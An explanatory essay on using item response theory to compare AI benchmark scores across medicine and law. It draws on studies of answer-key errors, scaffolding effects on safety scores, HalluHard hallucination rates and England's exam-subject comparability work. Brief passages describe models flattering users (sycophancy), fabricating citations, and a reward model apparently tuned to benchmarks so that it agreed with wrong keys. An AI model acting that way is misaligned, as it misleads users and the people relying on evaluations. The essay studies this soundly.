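Some differences between models have little to do with knowledge. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed answers from 1,348 models to 5,761 items in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They extended the Rasch model with a term for each combination of model and item:

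log-odds of a correct answer = θ − δ − D

D is the distance between the model and the item on a map estimated from the answers. A model is close to the items on which it does better than expected from its overall level.

On a task about following directions, the items formed two separate groups on the map, one with the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Multiple-choice tasks had similar patterns. Two versions of the model Mistral 7B correctly answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions about humorous misspellings. But one was about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

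Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from such patterns. Two models' totals differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing the estimated contribution of the answer category moved them hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. Part of that contribution could be legitimate, because items with different correct answers may also differ in content. But in a separate experiment with 18 models, the grouping was stronger when the scoring program compared option letters than when it compared the text of the options, so the scoring method causes some of the grouping.

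The balance of correct "Yes" and "No" answers could easily differ between a medical and a legal test. Suppose two models can reliably answer the same 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts and must guess on the rest. Of those 40, the correct answer is "No" for 28 and "Yes" for 12. A model that always guesses "No" will score 88, and one that always guesses "Yes" will score 72. On a medical test with the opposite balance, their scores would be reversed, even though neither model has more knowledge of either field.

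### Faulty questions

A question can also be unstable because its answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items, using answers from 114 models. They used a four-parameter model:

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) × P

P is the probability of a correct answer in the two-parameter model. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the answer key, for example by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches it. For a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, and d falls.

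Land and Bikel fitted the model to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the items that fit better with d at 0. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. When they left out the items with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made these judgments based on assessments from several strong models, so they may repeat some of the tested models' mistakes.

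The errors had three main sources. Some benchmarks label answers by a mechanical rule, such as whether a response meets a length limit, even if the other response is better. Others copied wrong answer keys from older benchmarks. Finally, some questions had duplicate options or depended on unstated conventions.

Faulty answer keys can give the wrong models higher scores. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it for those benchmarks.

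Wrong keys also lower the highest score a good system can get. If 1% of medical keys and 6% of legal keys were wrong, a perfect system would score 99 in medicine and 94 in law. Legal keys may be especially prone to error because the right answer can depend on the jurisdiction and the date. An automatic audit would need help from lawyers. For instance, after a court overrules a precedent, strong models with older training data may give the same outdated answer, and the audit could flag a correct new key as an error.

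### When the software around the model changes

Hospitals and law firms rarely use a bare model. They buy products in which other software, called a scaffold, divides up the work, calls the model and combines its answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores survive this change. The study covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in four configurations:

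- **Direct.** The model receives the question and answers it.
- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent.** A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the results.

Each model received 2,617 items in every configuration. The items tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), and whether models refused harmful requests but not harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

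Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by less than one point, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. These averages combine opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the study, reports that Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of items when asked directly and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%.

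This kind of result makes a link between fields fail. Suppose a medical product calls its model directly, a legal product uses map-reduce, and both are scored on the same sycophancy test. An analyst could estimate the effect of the legal set-up by running one model in both products. With Opus, the analyst would conclude that legal scores should be raised by about 17 points. With Llama 4, the analyst would conclude that they should be lowered by about 19 points. Neither correction would be right for the other model.

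Part of the map-reduce effect came from a change in the question. When the model split a multiple-choice item into parts, it usually left out the answer options, so the calls that handled the parts received something closer to an open question. Gringras restored the options for 200 bias and truthfulness items. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models in that check, but none of it for Llama 4.

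In a further experiment, Gringras gave five models multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. Open-ended scores were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for bias, but 9.2 points lower for MMLU. The format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, while Opus led in open-ended form, with 75.0% against 60.0%. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and judge. A comparison between a multiple-choice medical exam and a set of legal drafting tasks would have the same weakness.

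Gringras also calculated how consistently a composite of the four benchmarks separated the models. The result was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to establish whether the composite is useless or very good, and Gringras advises against basing deployment decisions on it.

The study has some weaknesses. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance but later replaced the sycophancy items because the original ones turned out to test factual knowledge. The sycophancy results exclude Gemini 3 Pro because a different version of Gemini answered those items. Claude Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software. Without Opus, the average effect of map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear.

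### Small, skewed and related samples of models

All these methods estimate the properties of questions from the answers of a sample of models. Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works on simulated answers, for which the true values are known. They generated the answers under three IRT models, using realistic question properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods. Across 18,000 combinations of conditions, the classical methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their estimates of question properties and rankings were unreliable when the sample of models was small or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

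Estimating how hard test questions are takes many models, however many questions the test has. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little to improve the estimates of the questions' difficulty and discrimination, which improved only when models were added. If only 15 legal products exist, a test with 5,000 legal questions could rank the products precisely and still give poor estimates of how hard each question is.

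Small samples exaggerate discrimination in particular. If an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items had only 28% of that discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the team assumed that extreme values are unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. An analyst who used a small sample of models to pick the most discriminating medical and legal items would overestimate discrimination in both fields, possibly by different amounts.

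Even a large sample of models gives imprecise difficulty estimates if nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail. If half of 100 models pass an item, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.2. If 97 pass, the standard error is almost 0.6, because there are only three failures from which to estimate the difficulty. Suppose current models pass nearly every medical item but only half the legal ones. The standard errors of the medical difficulties would then be about three times as large, and this would make any link between the two tests less certain.

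Related models reduce the amount of evidence further. If n models come in families of k, and the answers of relatives have a correlation of r after allowing for ability, the sample is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent models. A hundred models in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 18. The standard error for an item that half of them pass then rises from 0.2 to 0.47, so an analyst who treated the models as independent would report many shifts in difficulty that were only noise. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing their 114 models so that no two had answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. Doing the same for specialised medical and legal products could leave very few, since many may run on the same handful of general models.

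## Are systems less dependable in one field, or are its questions harder?

If most systems score lower in law than in medicine, they may be less dependable in law, or the legal items may be harder. No amount of data can show which explanation is right, because two different sets of dependability levels and item difficulties predict exactly the same answers. Psychometricians call this an identification problem. A larger sample of systems would only show more precisely how the legal items compare with one another.

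### Why the answers fit both explanations

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − δ, the system's trait level minus the item's difficulty. Give each system one trait level for medicine and another for law. Then add the same constant, c, to every system's legal trait level and to the difficulty of every legal item:

(θ + c) − (δ + c) = θ − δ

The constant cancels out, so the model predicts the same answers as before.

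Suppose systems A and B get 80% and 70% of medical items right, and 70% and 58% of legal ones. If all the medical items have a difficulty of 0, the systems' medical trait levels are 1.39 and 0.85. The legal scores fit any of these explanations:

| Explanation | A's legal trait level | B's legal trait level | Difficulty of legal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems are worse in law | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0 |
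| The legal items are harder | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| The legal items are much harder, and the systems are better in law | 2.35 | 1.81 | 1.50 |

In every row, trait level minus difficulty is 0.85 for A and 0.31 for B, which gives the observed 70% and 58%. The last row shows that a system can be more dependable in the field where it scores lower.

Some comparisons do not depend on c. A leads B by 0.54 in every row, because c cancels out when one legal trait level is subtracted from another. The answers also show whether A's lead differs between the fields. If A led B by 0.54 in medicine but trailed it by 0.3 in law, no value of c would remove that difference. A buyer could then conclude that A is the better choice for medicine and B for law, but not that A is better at medicine than at law.

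If discriminations can also differ between fields, the sizes of the leads can't be compared across fields either. Wallin and Huang (2026) show in *Differential Item Functioning* that an analyst can then stretch the trait scale as well as shift it. Doubling every legal trait level and difficulty while halving every legal discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles A's legal lead over B.

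At least in simple models, only a little information is missing. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) considers two groups that answer the same items, with discriminations that don't depend on the group. With three or more items and large enough groups, the data determine everything except the constant c, and one trustworthy number from outside the data would determine that too.

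### Three ways to link two tests

IRT has a reputation for solving this problem. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, recommend it because an average score mixes a model's ability with the difficulty of its questions. One of their examples is hospitals that test models on patient data they cannot share, so that each hospital's questions are different. But IRT can separate ability from difficulty across two tests only if something connects them. Exam boards use three designs to make the connection:

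| Design | What the analyst does | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Same systems | Gives both tests to one set of systems | These systems are, on average, equally dependable in both fields |
| Anchor items | Puts some items in both tests | The anchors are equally hard in both fields |
| Equivalent groups | Splits the systems at random and gives each half one test | The halves are equally good, and systems are, on average, equally dependable in both fields |

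Linking designs come from a setting where two tests measure much the same thing. Kolen's chapter on these designs covers only tests meant to measure the same or similar traits.

#### Same systems

Suppose 50 general-purpose models take both tests, and the analyst sets the average item difficulty in each field to 0. The models average 1.1 on the medical scale and 0.6 on the legal one. If they are equally dependable in both fields, the legal items must be 0.5 harder on average, so the analyst adds 0.5 to every legal score. A legal product that scored 0.9 then rises to 1.4 and ranks above a medical product that scored 1.2.

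This design assumes that AI is no less dependable in law than in medicine, so it can't test whether that is true. If the 50 models were worse in law by 0.5, the correction would hide the difference and put the legal product above a better medical one. The corrected scores do show how each product compares with a typical general-purpose model in its own field, which could help a buyer decide whether a specialised product is worth its price.

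Truong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to answers from 172 language models on 22 sets of questions, which included tests of capability and safety. It predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.83 when each language model had one ability for all 22 sets, and 0.87 when it had a separate ability for each set. A single ability therefore works fairly well, although some language models are relatively better at some sets than at others. The comparison would not reveal a weakness that all the language models share. If they were all undependable on one set, the Rasch model would give those questions high difficulty estimates.

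#### Anchor items

To compare medicine and law, an analyst would have to write pairs of questions, one from each field, that test the same skill. The analyst would then have to decide which pairs are equally hard, and can't tell this from the systems' answers.

An example from Wallin and Huang, applied here to medicine and law, shows what happens if the choice is wrong. There are five pairs of items, and systems are equally dependable in both fields. Three pairs are equally hard, but the legal version of pair 4 is easier by 0.6 and that of pair 5 by 0.8. An analyst who doesn't know this picks pair 5 as the anchor:

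| | True values | With pair 5 as the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 to 3: how much easier in law | 0 | −0.8 |
| Pair 4: how much easier in law | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Pair 5: how much easier in law | 0.8 | 0 |
| How much better the systems are in law | 0 | 0.8 |

The predicted answers are the same in both columns. In the second, the three sound pairs seem harder in law, and the systems seem more dependable there.

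Pairs 1 and 5 differ by 0.8 in how their difficulty changes between the fields, but the data don't show which pair causes the difference. One solution is to choose the value of c that minimizes the total size of the differences, which amounts to using the median pair as the reference. In this example the median is 0, so the method finds the true values, but only because most of the pairs are sound. If three of the five legal versions were easier, the median would be wrong.

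*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes a similar case from teaching. Two groups of students took versions of an exam with different questions from the same categories. The choice of anchor question changed which categories seemed harder for one group.

#### Equivalent groups

Exam boards split candidates at random between two papers when it would be impractical for everyone to sit both. Random splitting is of little use in AI testing, because a general-purpose model can take both tests and nobody can assign a specialised product to medicine or law at random. It also adds error. If trait levels have a standard deviation of 1 and each half contains 50 unrelated models, the difference between the halves' mean trait levels has a standard error of 0.2.

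### When linked scores are interchangeable

Software will calculate a conversion between almost any two tests, whether or not it makes sense. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out when test users can treat converted scores as interchangeable. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, lists their five requirements:

1. Both tests measure the same trait.
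2. Both tests are equally reliable.
3. The conversion is symmetrical, so converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score.
4. It makes no difference to a test taker which test it takes.
5. The conversion is the same for every population of test takers.

The symmetry requirement rules out using ordinary statistical prediction to put the two scores on one scale, though prediction is still useful for guessing how a medical system would do in law. Suppose medical and legal scores have a correlation of 0.8. A system one standard deviation above average in medicine has a predicted legal score 0.8 standard deviations above average. Predicting its medical score from that figure gives 0.64 standard deviations above average, instead of the original one.

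Fisher agrees that scores ought to be comparable but thinks Dorans and Holland ignored established measurement theory. They had warned that when an analyst links unsuitable tests, there is "rarely any indication in the data to alert us". Fisher replies that model-fit statistics and scatterplots provide plenty of warnings. He is right that such checks can catch an item that has become harder relative to the others, or a system with an odd pattern of results. But Dorans and Holland's warning holds if every legal item is harder by the same amount, because the Rasch model then fits perfectly and the checks detect nothing.

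Test specialists have been cautious about linking even tests of school subjects. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a US National Academies report from a committee chaired by Holland, uses "equating" only for versions of a single test with the same blueprint, about the same difficulty and reliability, the same testing conditions and the same purpose. The report concluded that putting all the state and commercial achievement tests in the United States on one scale was not feasible. Studies that linked scales continued to multiply, and *Uncommon Measures Revisited* (Dorans, 2020) restated the report's conclusions in response.

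Medical and legal tests of AI don't share a blueprint, so by this standard nobody can equate them. A looser link might be good enough for some decisions. The fifth requirement is the easiest to check, because an analyst can link the tests using one group of systems, repeat this with another group, and see whether the score conversion changes.

### A benchmark that covers both fields

HalluHard, the hallucination benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, makes such a check possible because the same systems answered its medical and legal questions. For each field, the test worked as follows:

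1. The team took 100 opening questions, drawn from existing question sets in law and generated from guidelines in medicine.
2. The tested model answered, with instructions to cite a source for each factual statement. Another language model then asked two follow-up questions, which made three answers per conversation.
3. The team sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 per field.
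4. The judge searched for each cited source. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist, did not match the citation or did not fully support the claim.

Admissions of uncertainty and claims whose sources the judge could not open did not count as hallucinations. The second exclusion could make systems look more dependable than they are in a field whose sources are often behind a paywall.

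GPT-5.2-thinking (GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning switched on) and Claude Opus 4.5 both took the test with and without web search:

| System | Law | Medicine | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 1.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | −0.18 |

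The percentages show the share of claims that were hallucinated. The gap is the medical log-odds minus the legal log-odds, so a positive number means a higher hallucination rate in medicine. For GPT-5.2-thinking without search, the gap is 1.05 − (−0.69), or about 1.73.

If the medical items were harder by a fixed amount for every system, the gap would be roughly the same in each row. It is fairly steady across the 15 configurations without search that Fan and colleagues tested, with a median of 1.83 and 12 of the 15 between 1.5 and 2.1. An analyst who saw only these results might well subtract about 1.8 from every medical result.

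That correction fails when systems can search. A correction of 1.99, based on Opus's results without search, would convert its medical rate with search of 29.2% to a legal rate of 5.3%, but its actual legal rate with search was 33.0%. The conversion between the fields therefore depends on whether a system can search, which violates Dorans and Holland's fifth requirement.

Chance doesn't explain the 2.17 change in Opus's gap. Claims from one conversation are not independent, since a model may repeat an invented source in later answers. But even if all 15 claims in each conversation were right or wrong together, the change would be more than four standard errors. The reversed gap of −0.18 could easily be chance, so Opus with search may do equally well on the two sets of questions.

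Search reduced hallucinations much more in medicine than in law. It cut Opus's log-odds of a hallucination by 2.67 in medicine and 0.50 in law. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it cut them by 1.09 in medicine and left the legal result almost unchanged. This may be because many medical items depended on the exact content of a guideline that a search could find. Whatever the reason, the difficulty of these items depends on the tools a system has.

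#### A ranking that reverses

These results also show that comparing systems across fields can rank the worse one higher. Suppose a hospital uses GPT-5.2-thinking with search, and a law firm uses Claude Opus 4.5 without search. The law firm's system seems more dependable because it hallucinates in 44.8% of legal claims, while the hospital's hallucinates in 48.8% of medical claims.

The hospital's system did better than the law firm's in both fields. Its rate was lower in law (35.6% against 44.8%) and in medicine (48.8% against 85.6%). It looks worse only because its rate on the medical test is compared with the law firm's rate on the legal test.

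#### How firm the numbers are

The size of the gap also depends on a model's reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's legal rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at its three settings. Using one setting in law and another in medicine could therefore change GPT-5.2's gap considerably, even if the questions stayed the same.

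The automated judge may also contribute to the difference between the fields. A human annotator reviewed 100 of its decisions on legal questions and agreed with it 94% of the time on whether the source was real and 86% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The team's other check covered research questions, so neither check tested the judge on medicine.

A later study gives some reason to think that false alarms inflate medical hallucination rates. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested an automatic verifier on claims about heart disease guidelines. Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the hallucinations the verifier flagged were real, depending on how the system retrieved its sources. If half of the medical claims that HalluHard flagged for Opus without search were also false alarms, Opus's medical rate would fall from 85.6%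 to about 43%, close to its legal rate. That figure is only an illustration, because HalluHard uses a different judge and false alarms tend to make up a larger share of flagged claims when real hallucinations are rare.

Newer models make fewer errors, but the newer results don't separate the fields. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate is roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on a combined set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI chose prompts on which models were especially likely to hallucinate. If 70% of the old model's errors were in medical answers, an 86% fall in those errors would account for the whole improvement, with no improvement in the legal or financial answers.

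### Obscure facts

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment to find out whether the subject itself affects hallucination. They wrote 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research papers and science. In the arts and research, they compared two kinds of question:

- Niche questions concerned real but little-known things, such as works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.
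- Fabricated questions concerned artworks and papers that did not exist.

Both kinds of question used the same templates, so the wording stayed constant while the type of knowledge changed. For instance, a model might have to identify who wrote a paper that was either obscure or invented.

Fan and colleagues found that models' responses did not clearly depend on subject, but differed greatly between the two kinds of question. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented papers, and tended to give false answers to questions about obscure ones. The team suggests that a model can detect when its training data contains nothing about a paper, but that a little information about an obscure paper makes it more likely to guess.

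This is useful evidence that obscurity matters, but weaker evidence that the subject has no effect. Each subject had only 50 questions of each type, so at a hallucination rate of about 50%, two subjects could differ by almost 20 percentage points without reaching statistical significance. The experiment also left out medicine and law, and its short questions led models to decline to answer more often than the long conversations in the main test did.

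The coding results are consistent with this. Most models hallucinated least in Python, which is far more common online than the other three languages tested. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses and 63.3% of its Scala responses.

Differences in how obscure the tested facts are could explain much of the gap in hallucination rates between medicine and law. A famous court case appears in thousands of documents, while a dosage threshold in one guideline's table may appear in very few. If the legal set contained more famous cases and the medical set more such details, models would hallucinate more in medicine even if they did equally well in both fields on equally obscure facts. Fan and colleagues didn't measure how obscure the items in either set were, so this remains a hypothesis.

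Obscurity also differs between models. Fan and colleagues note that it depends on what was in a model's training data and when that data ended. GPT-5.2's ended in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's in May 2025, so a guideline published in June 2025 could be familiar to GPT-5.2 but unknown to Opus. The Rasch model can't represent this difference because it assigns each item a single difficulty.

### Hard and easy parts of the law

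Even a fixed correction to scores between medicine and law would require a typical difficulty for each field, but legal questions vary widely in difficulty. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, spending about four hours on each. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions, and had up to three hours per question.

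The questions have an average of 9.4 grading criteria each. An answer passes only if it meets all of its question's criteria and its citations check out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of questions but earned 85.4% of the available marks with partial credit.

The 13 models' average pass rate was 44.2% in health law (the law governing health care), 32.2% in administrative and regulatory law, and 14.9% in family law. The difference between health and family law is 1.51 in log-odds, not far below the typical difference of 1.83 between medicine and law in HalluHard. This time, the models, judge and scoring rule were the same for all three fields.

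The 29-point difference between the 58 health questions and the 45 family questions is unlikely to be luck. It is about five standard errors, even after allowing for models' tendency to pass or fail the same questions. However, 37.8% of the questions belong to more than one area.

The low pass rate in family law raises the identification problem again, because the models may be worse at family law or the family questions may be harder. Drozdov and colleagues found several things that made questions harder in any area:

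- Models passed 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Longer lists give a model more chances to fail. If it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass 59% of questions with five criteria and 25% of those with 13.
- Models passed 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, and 29.9% of the others. The difference shrank but did not disappear after the team adjusted for the number of criteria and sources and for the area of law.
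- Each additional source that a correct answer needed lowered the odds of passing by about 7%, after the same kind of adjustment.

Drozdov and colleagues included the area of law in this analysis but did not publish its estimated effect. The family law questions may have had longer lists of criteria or more conflicting authorities. Even if adjusting for these features removed the whole difference, someone would still have to decide whether those features were accidents of the test or typical of family lawyers' work. If real family cases involve more conflicting authorities, a system that handles conflicts badly is less dependable in family law.

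Without tools, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, a drop of 2.06 in log-odds. In HalluHard, search changed Opus 4.5's legal results by only 0.50 in log-odds and GPT-5.2-thinking's hardly at all. The two benchmarks differ in their models, tools and scoring rules, but the contrast suggests that the effect of search on legal work depends on which legal questions the test contains.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found an even larger difference between two kinds of legal source that models cited in their exam answers. The models hallucinated in 66.9% of their references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to laws, a gap of 2.45 in log-odds. They hallucinated less often when they received the relevant legal provisions with the question. A legal test built around statutes could make a system look far more dependable than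 a legal test built around case law.

The mix of questions alone can change a legal score substantially. On a test with items like those of Drozdov and colleagues, the same 13 models would pass about 38% if there were four health questions for every family question, and about 21% if the proportions were reversed.

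## What happened when an exam regulator compared subjects?

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has worked for more than a decade on a problem much like comparing medical and legal scores. Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16, usually in eight to eleven subjects, and A levels at about 18, usually in three to five. Universities and school league tables often treat a grade in one subject as equal to the same grade in another. Science and language teachers have long complained that examiners grade their subjects more severely, so that a B in physics or French may take as much ability as an A in another subject.

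The question of how to compare subjects is older than Ofqual. Newton (2015), in *A Recent History of Regulatory Perspectives on Inter-Subject Comparability in England*, quotes a 1939 report on university scholarships, which officials awarded by comparing candidates in history with candidates in mathematics. The report said that "no final theoretical answer" was available, and Newton thinks this is still true.

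### How the comparison works

Ofqual's *Inter-Subject Comparability of Exam Standards in GCSE and A Level* (2015) treats all the subjects as one long test. Each subject is an item, and a pupil's grade is the score on it. The analysts used national results from 2010 to 2013 and proceeded as follows:

1. They turned the grades into numbers. At GCSE, a G became 0 and an A*, then the top grade, became 7.
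2. They fitted a version of the Rasch model that allows several grades per item: log-odds of grade k rather than grade k − 1 = θ − δₖ. Here θ is the pupil's level of a general trait, and each grade in each subject has its own δₖ.
3. They defined the difficulty of a grade as the trait level at which a pupil's expected result is half a grade below it.
4. They divided differences in difficulty by the average gap between neighbouring grades, which expresses them in grades.

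Pupils who take several subjects link the subjects' scales. If pupils who take both art and French tend to get better grades in art, the model estimates that French is harder. Few pupils may take both Latin and physical education, but nearly all take English and mathematics, which link Latin to physical education.

On this scale, a pupil with a trait level of 1.0 would get a B in GCSE art but a C in French. At A level, a pupil able to get an A in graphics would get a C in physics. The identification problem applies here too, because the same results could mean either that French exams are harder or that English pupils are worse at French.

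### How large and how stable the differences are

In the 2013 results, the hardest GCSE subjects were about one grade harder than the easiest, excluding Latin, which was harder still. At A level the gap was nearly two grades, excluding further mathematics. The sciences and modern languages were among the hardest A levels, and film and media studies were among the easiest.

The difference in difficulty between two subjects could also change with the grade. An A* in GCSE English was harder to get than an A* in geography by 0.63 on the log-odds scale, but an E in English was easier by 2.47, or about a whole grade. Applying the same correction at every grade would therefore be wrong for many pupils, as it is for two tests with unequal loadings.

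The latest annual report is Brylka and He (2025), in *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024*. It expresses these differences in grades:

| 2024 results | GCSE | A level (without Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between easiest and hardest subject | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of subject difficulty | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Average change in rank since 2023 | 1.1 places | 0.8 places |
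| Average change in rank since 2019 | 2.1 places | 1.6 places |

On the same grading scale, the GCSE gap between subjects shrank from 4.9 grades in 2019 to 4.0 in 2024. The four-grade gap does not mean that subjects have drifted apart since 2013, because the newer analysis includes smaller subjects, such as Polish and Urdu, and GCSEs now have a different scale, from 9 at the top to 1.

An average move of one or two places is small when each level has about 40 subjects. The order is less stable at the top grades. Between 2023 and 2024, A level Chinese moved 28 places towards the easier end at A* and eight places towards the harder end at C.

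A stable order is also weaker evidence than it seems. Exam boards set grade boundaries partly by predicting results from pupils' earlier attainment, which carries each subject's standard forward from year to year. If a subject was graded too severely in 2010, this method would tend to keep it that way. Ofqual says this is a likely reason for the stability.

The order of difficulty also depends on how analysts measure ability. Latin looked easier than most GCSEs when Ofqual compared pupils by their end-of-primary-school tests, but it was the hardest when Ofqual compared them by their other GCSE grades. This may be because schools that teach Latin tend to get good results in every subject.

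### Do all subjects measure one trait?

The method assumes that results in every subject reflect one trait, which researchers often call general academic ability. The 2015 analysis found some support for this. The Rasch model accounted for about 78% of the variance in GCSE grades and 83% in A level grades, and the analysts found no meaningful second trait in the remaining variance.

However, Ofqual had first removed the 7% of GCSE pupils and 10% of A level pupils whose results fitted the model worst. Art, music and drama fitted less well than the sciences. Ofqual also points out that the trait is whatever the chosen subjects have in common, not something anyone designed, so subjects that correlate strongly with one another tend to dominate it. A single exam has a stronger basis because someone writes its questions to cover a defined syllabus.

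The general studies A level shows how a difficulty estimate can go wrong. According to the statistics, a high grade in it was harder to get than one in almost any other subject. In *A policy position for Ofqual on inter-subject comparability*, a paper for Ofqual's board, Opposs (2016) did not believe this, and noted that many universities valued the subject less than other A levels. Grades were probably low because pupils put less time and effort into it. The Rasch model has no term for effort, so the low grades raised the subject's estimated difficulty.

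Teaching time, teaching quality and pupils' motivation can have the same effect. Brylka and He therefore warn against concluding from the statistics alone that a subject's grading is harsh or lenient.

### What happens when pupils choose their subjects

Pupils also tend to choose subjects they are good at. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation that had opposed statistical alignment, tested how this affects the estimates. His paper *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty* (2016) simulated 10,000 pupils who could take mathematics, physics, chemistry and art. Scores in mathematics and the sciences correlated at 0.9 with one another and 0.5 with art. Every subject had the same spread of grades, with an average of about 4.67 on a scale where a C is 5 and an A* is 8, so all four were equally hard by definition.

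Bramley then had each pupil take only their best two subjects. Pupils who took art and one other subject averaged 0.8 to 0.9 of a grade higher in art than in the other subject. For example, those who took art and mathematics averaged 5.43 in art and 4.56 in mathematics. An analyst who saw only these results would conclude that art was almost a grade easier.

The gap appears because a pupil who is weak at physics is probably weak at chemistry and mathematics too, but may still be good at art. Art is therefore often the best subject for pupils who are mediocre at science, and their lower grades in science make it look hard.

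Bramley also applied Kelly's method, which Scotland has used to adjust for subject difficulty. It would have moved pupils who took art and those who didn't 0.86 of a grade apart, although no correction was needed. Pupils' choice of subjects also made the subjects look more alike than they were. The correlation between art and the other subjects rose from 0.48 among all pupils to about 0.75 among those who took both, so real exam data may exaggerate the evidence for a single trait.

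The simulation is deliberately simple. Real pupils don't know in advance which subjects they will do best in, and some need a weaker subject for their chosen career. Bramley presents the simulation as an illustration and leaves open who should bear the burden of proof. The bias should be smaller at GCSE, where everyone takes English and mathematics.

### Universities compare grades anyway

Robert Coe, an education researcher whose work the 2015 paper discusses, argued that subjects may need aligning when people use their grades interchangeably. UCAS, the university admissions service, gives an A level grade the same number of points whatever the subject. If physics is a grade harder than film studies, an applicant loses points by choosing physics. Universities that add up the points are assuming that the grades are equal, even if the regulator declines to align the subjects.

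Some places, such as the Australian states, do adjust by putting results from different subjects on a common scale. An independent committee said in 2004 that this required a "rather heroic assumption" that all exams measure essentially the same thing. Newton traces the disagreement to two meanings of comparability. Two grades can be called comparable because equally able pupils have the same chance of getting them, or because they represent the same level of knowledge and skill. The statistics are mainly evidence about equal chances, while exam boards try to keep the level of knowledge and skill constant within each subject.

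Coe's argument is strong when someone adds grades together, but it doesn't show that the Rasch estimates are the right correction. Bramley's simulation shows that a correction can itself be unfair by almost a grade.

### The 2017 policy

Opposs recommended that Ofqual should not align all subjects, but should adjust individual ones in exceptional cases with compelling evidence. Ofqual announced this policy in April 2017. Opposs gave several reasons:

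- Nobody could say with confidence what the difficulty statistics measured, and subject choice might have produced some of the differences.
- Research suggested that changing the standards of some subjects would have only small effects on school rankings.
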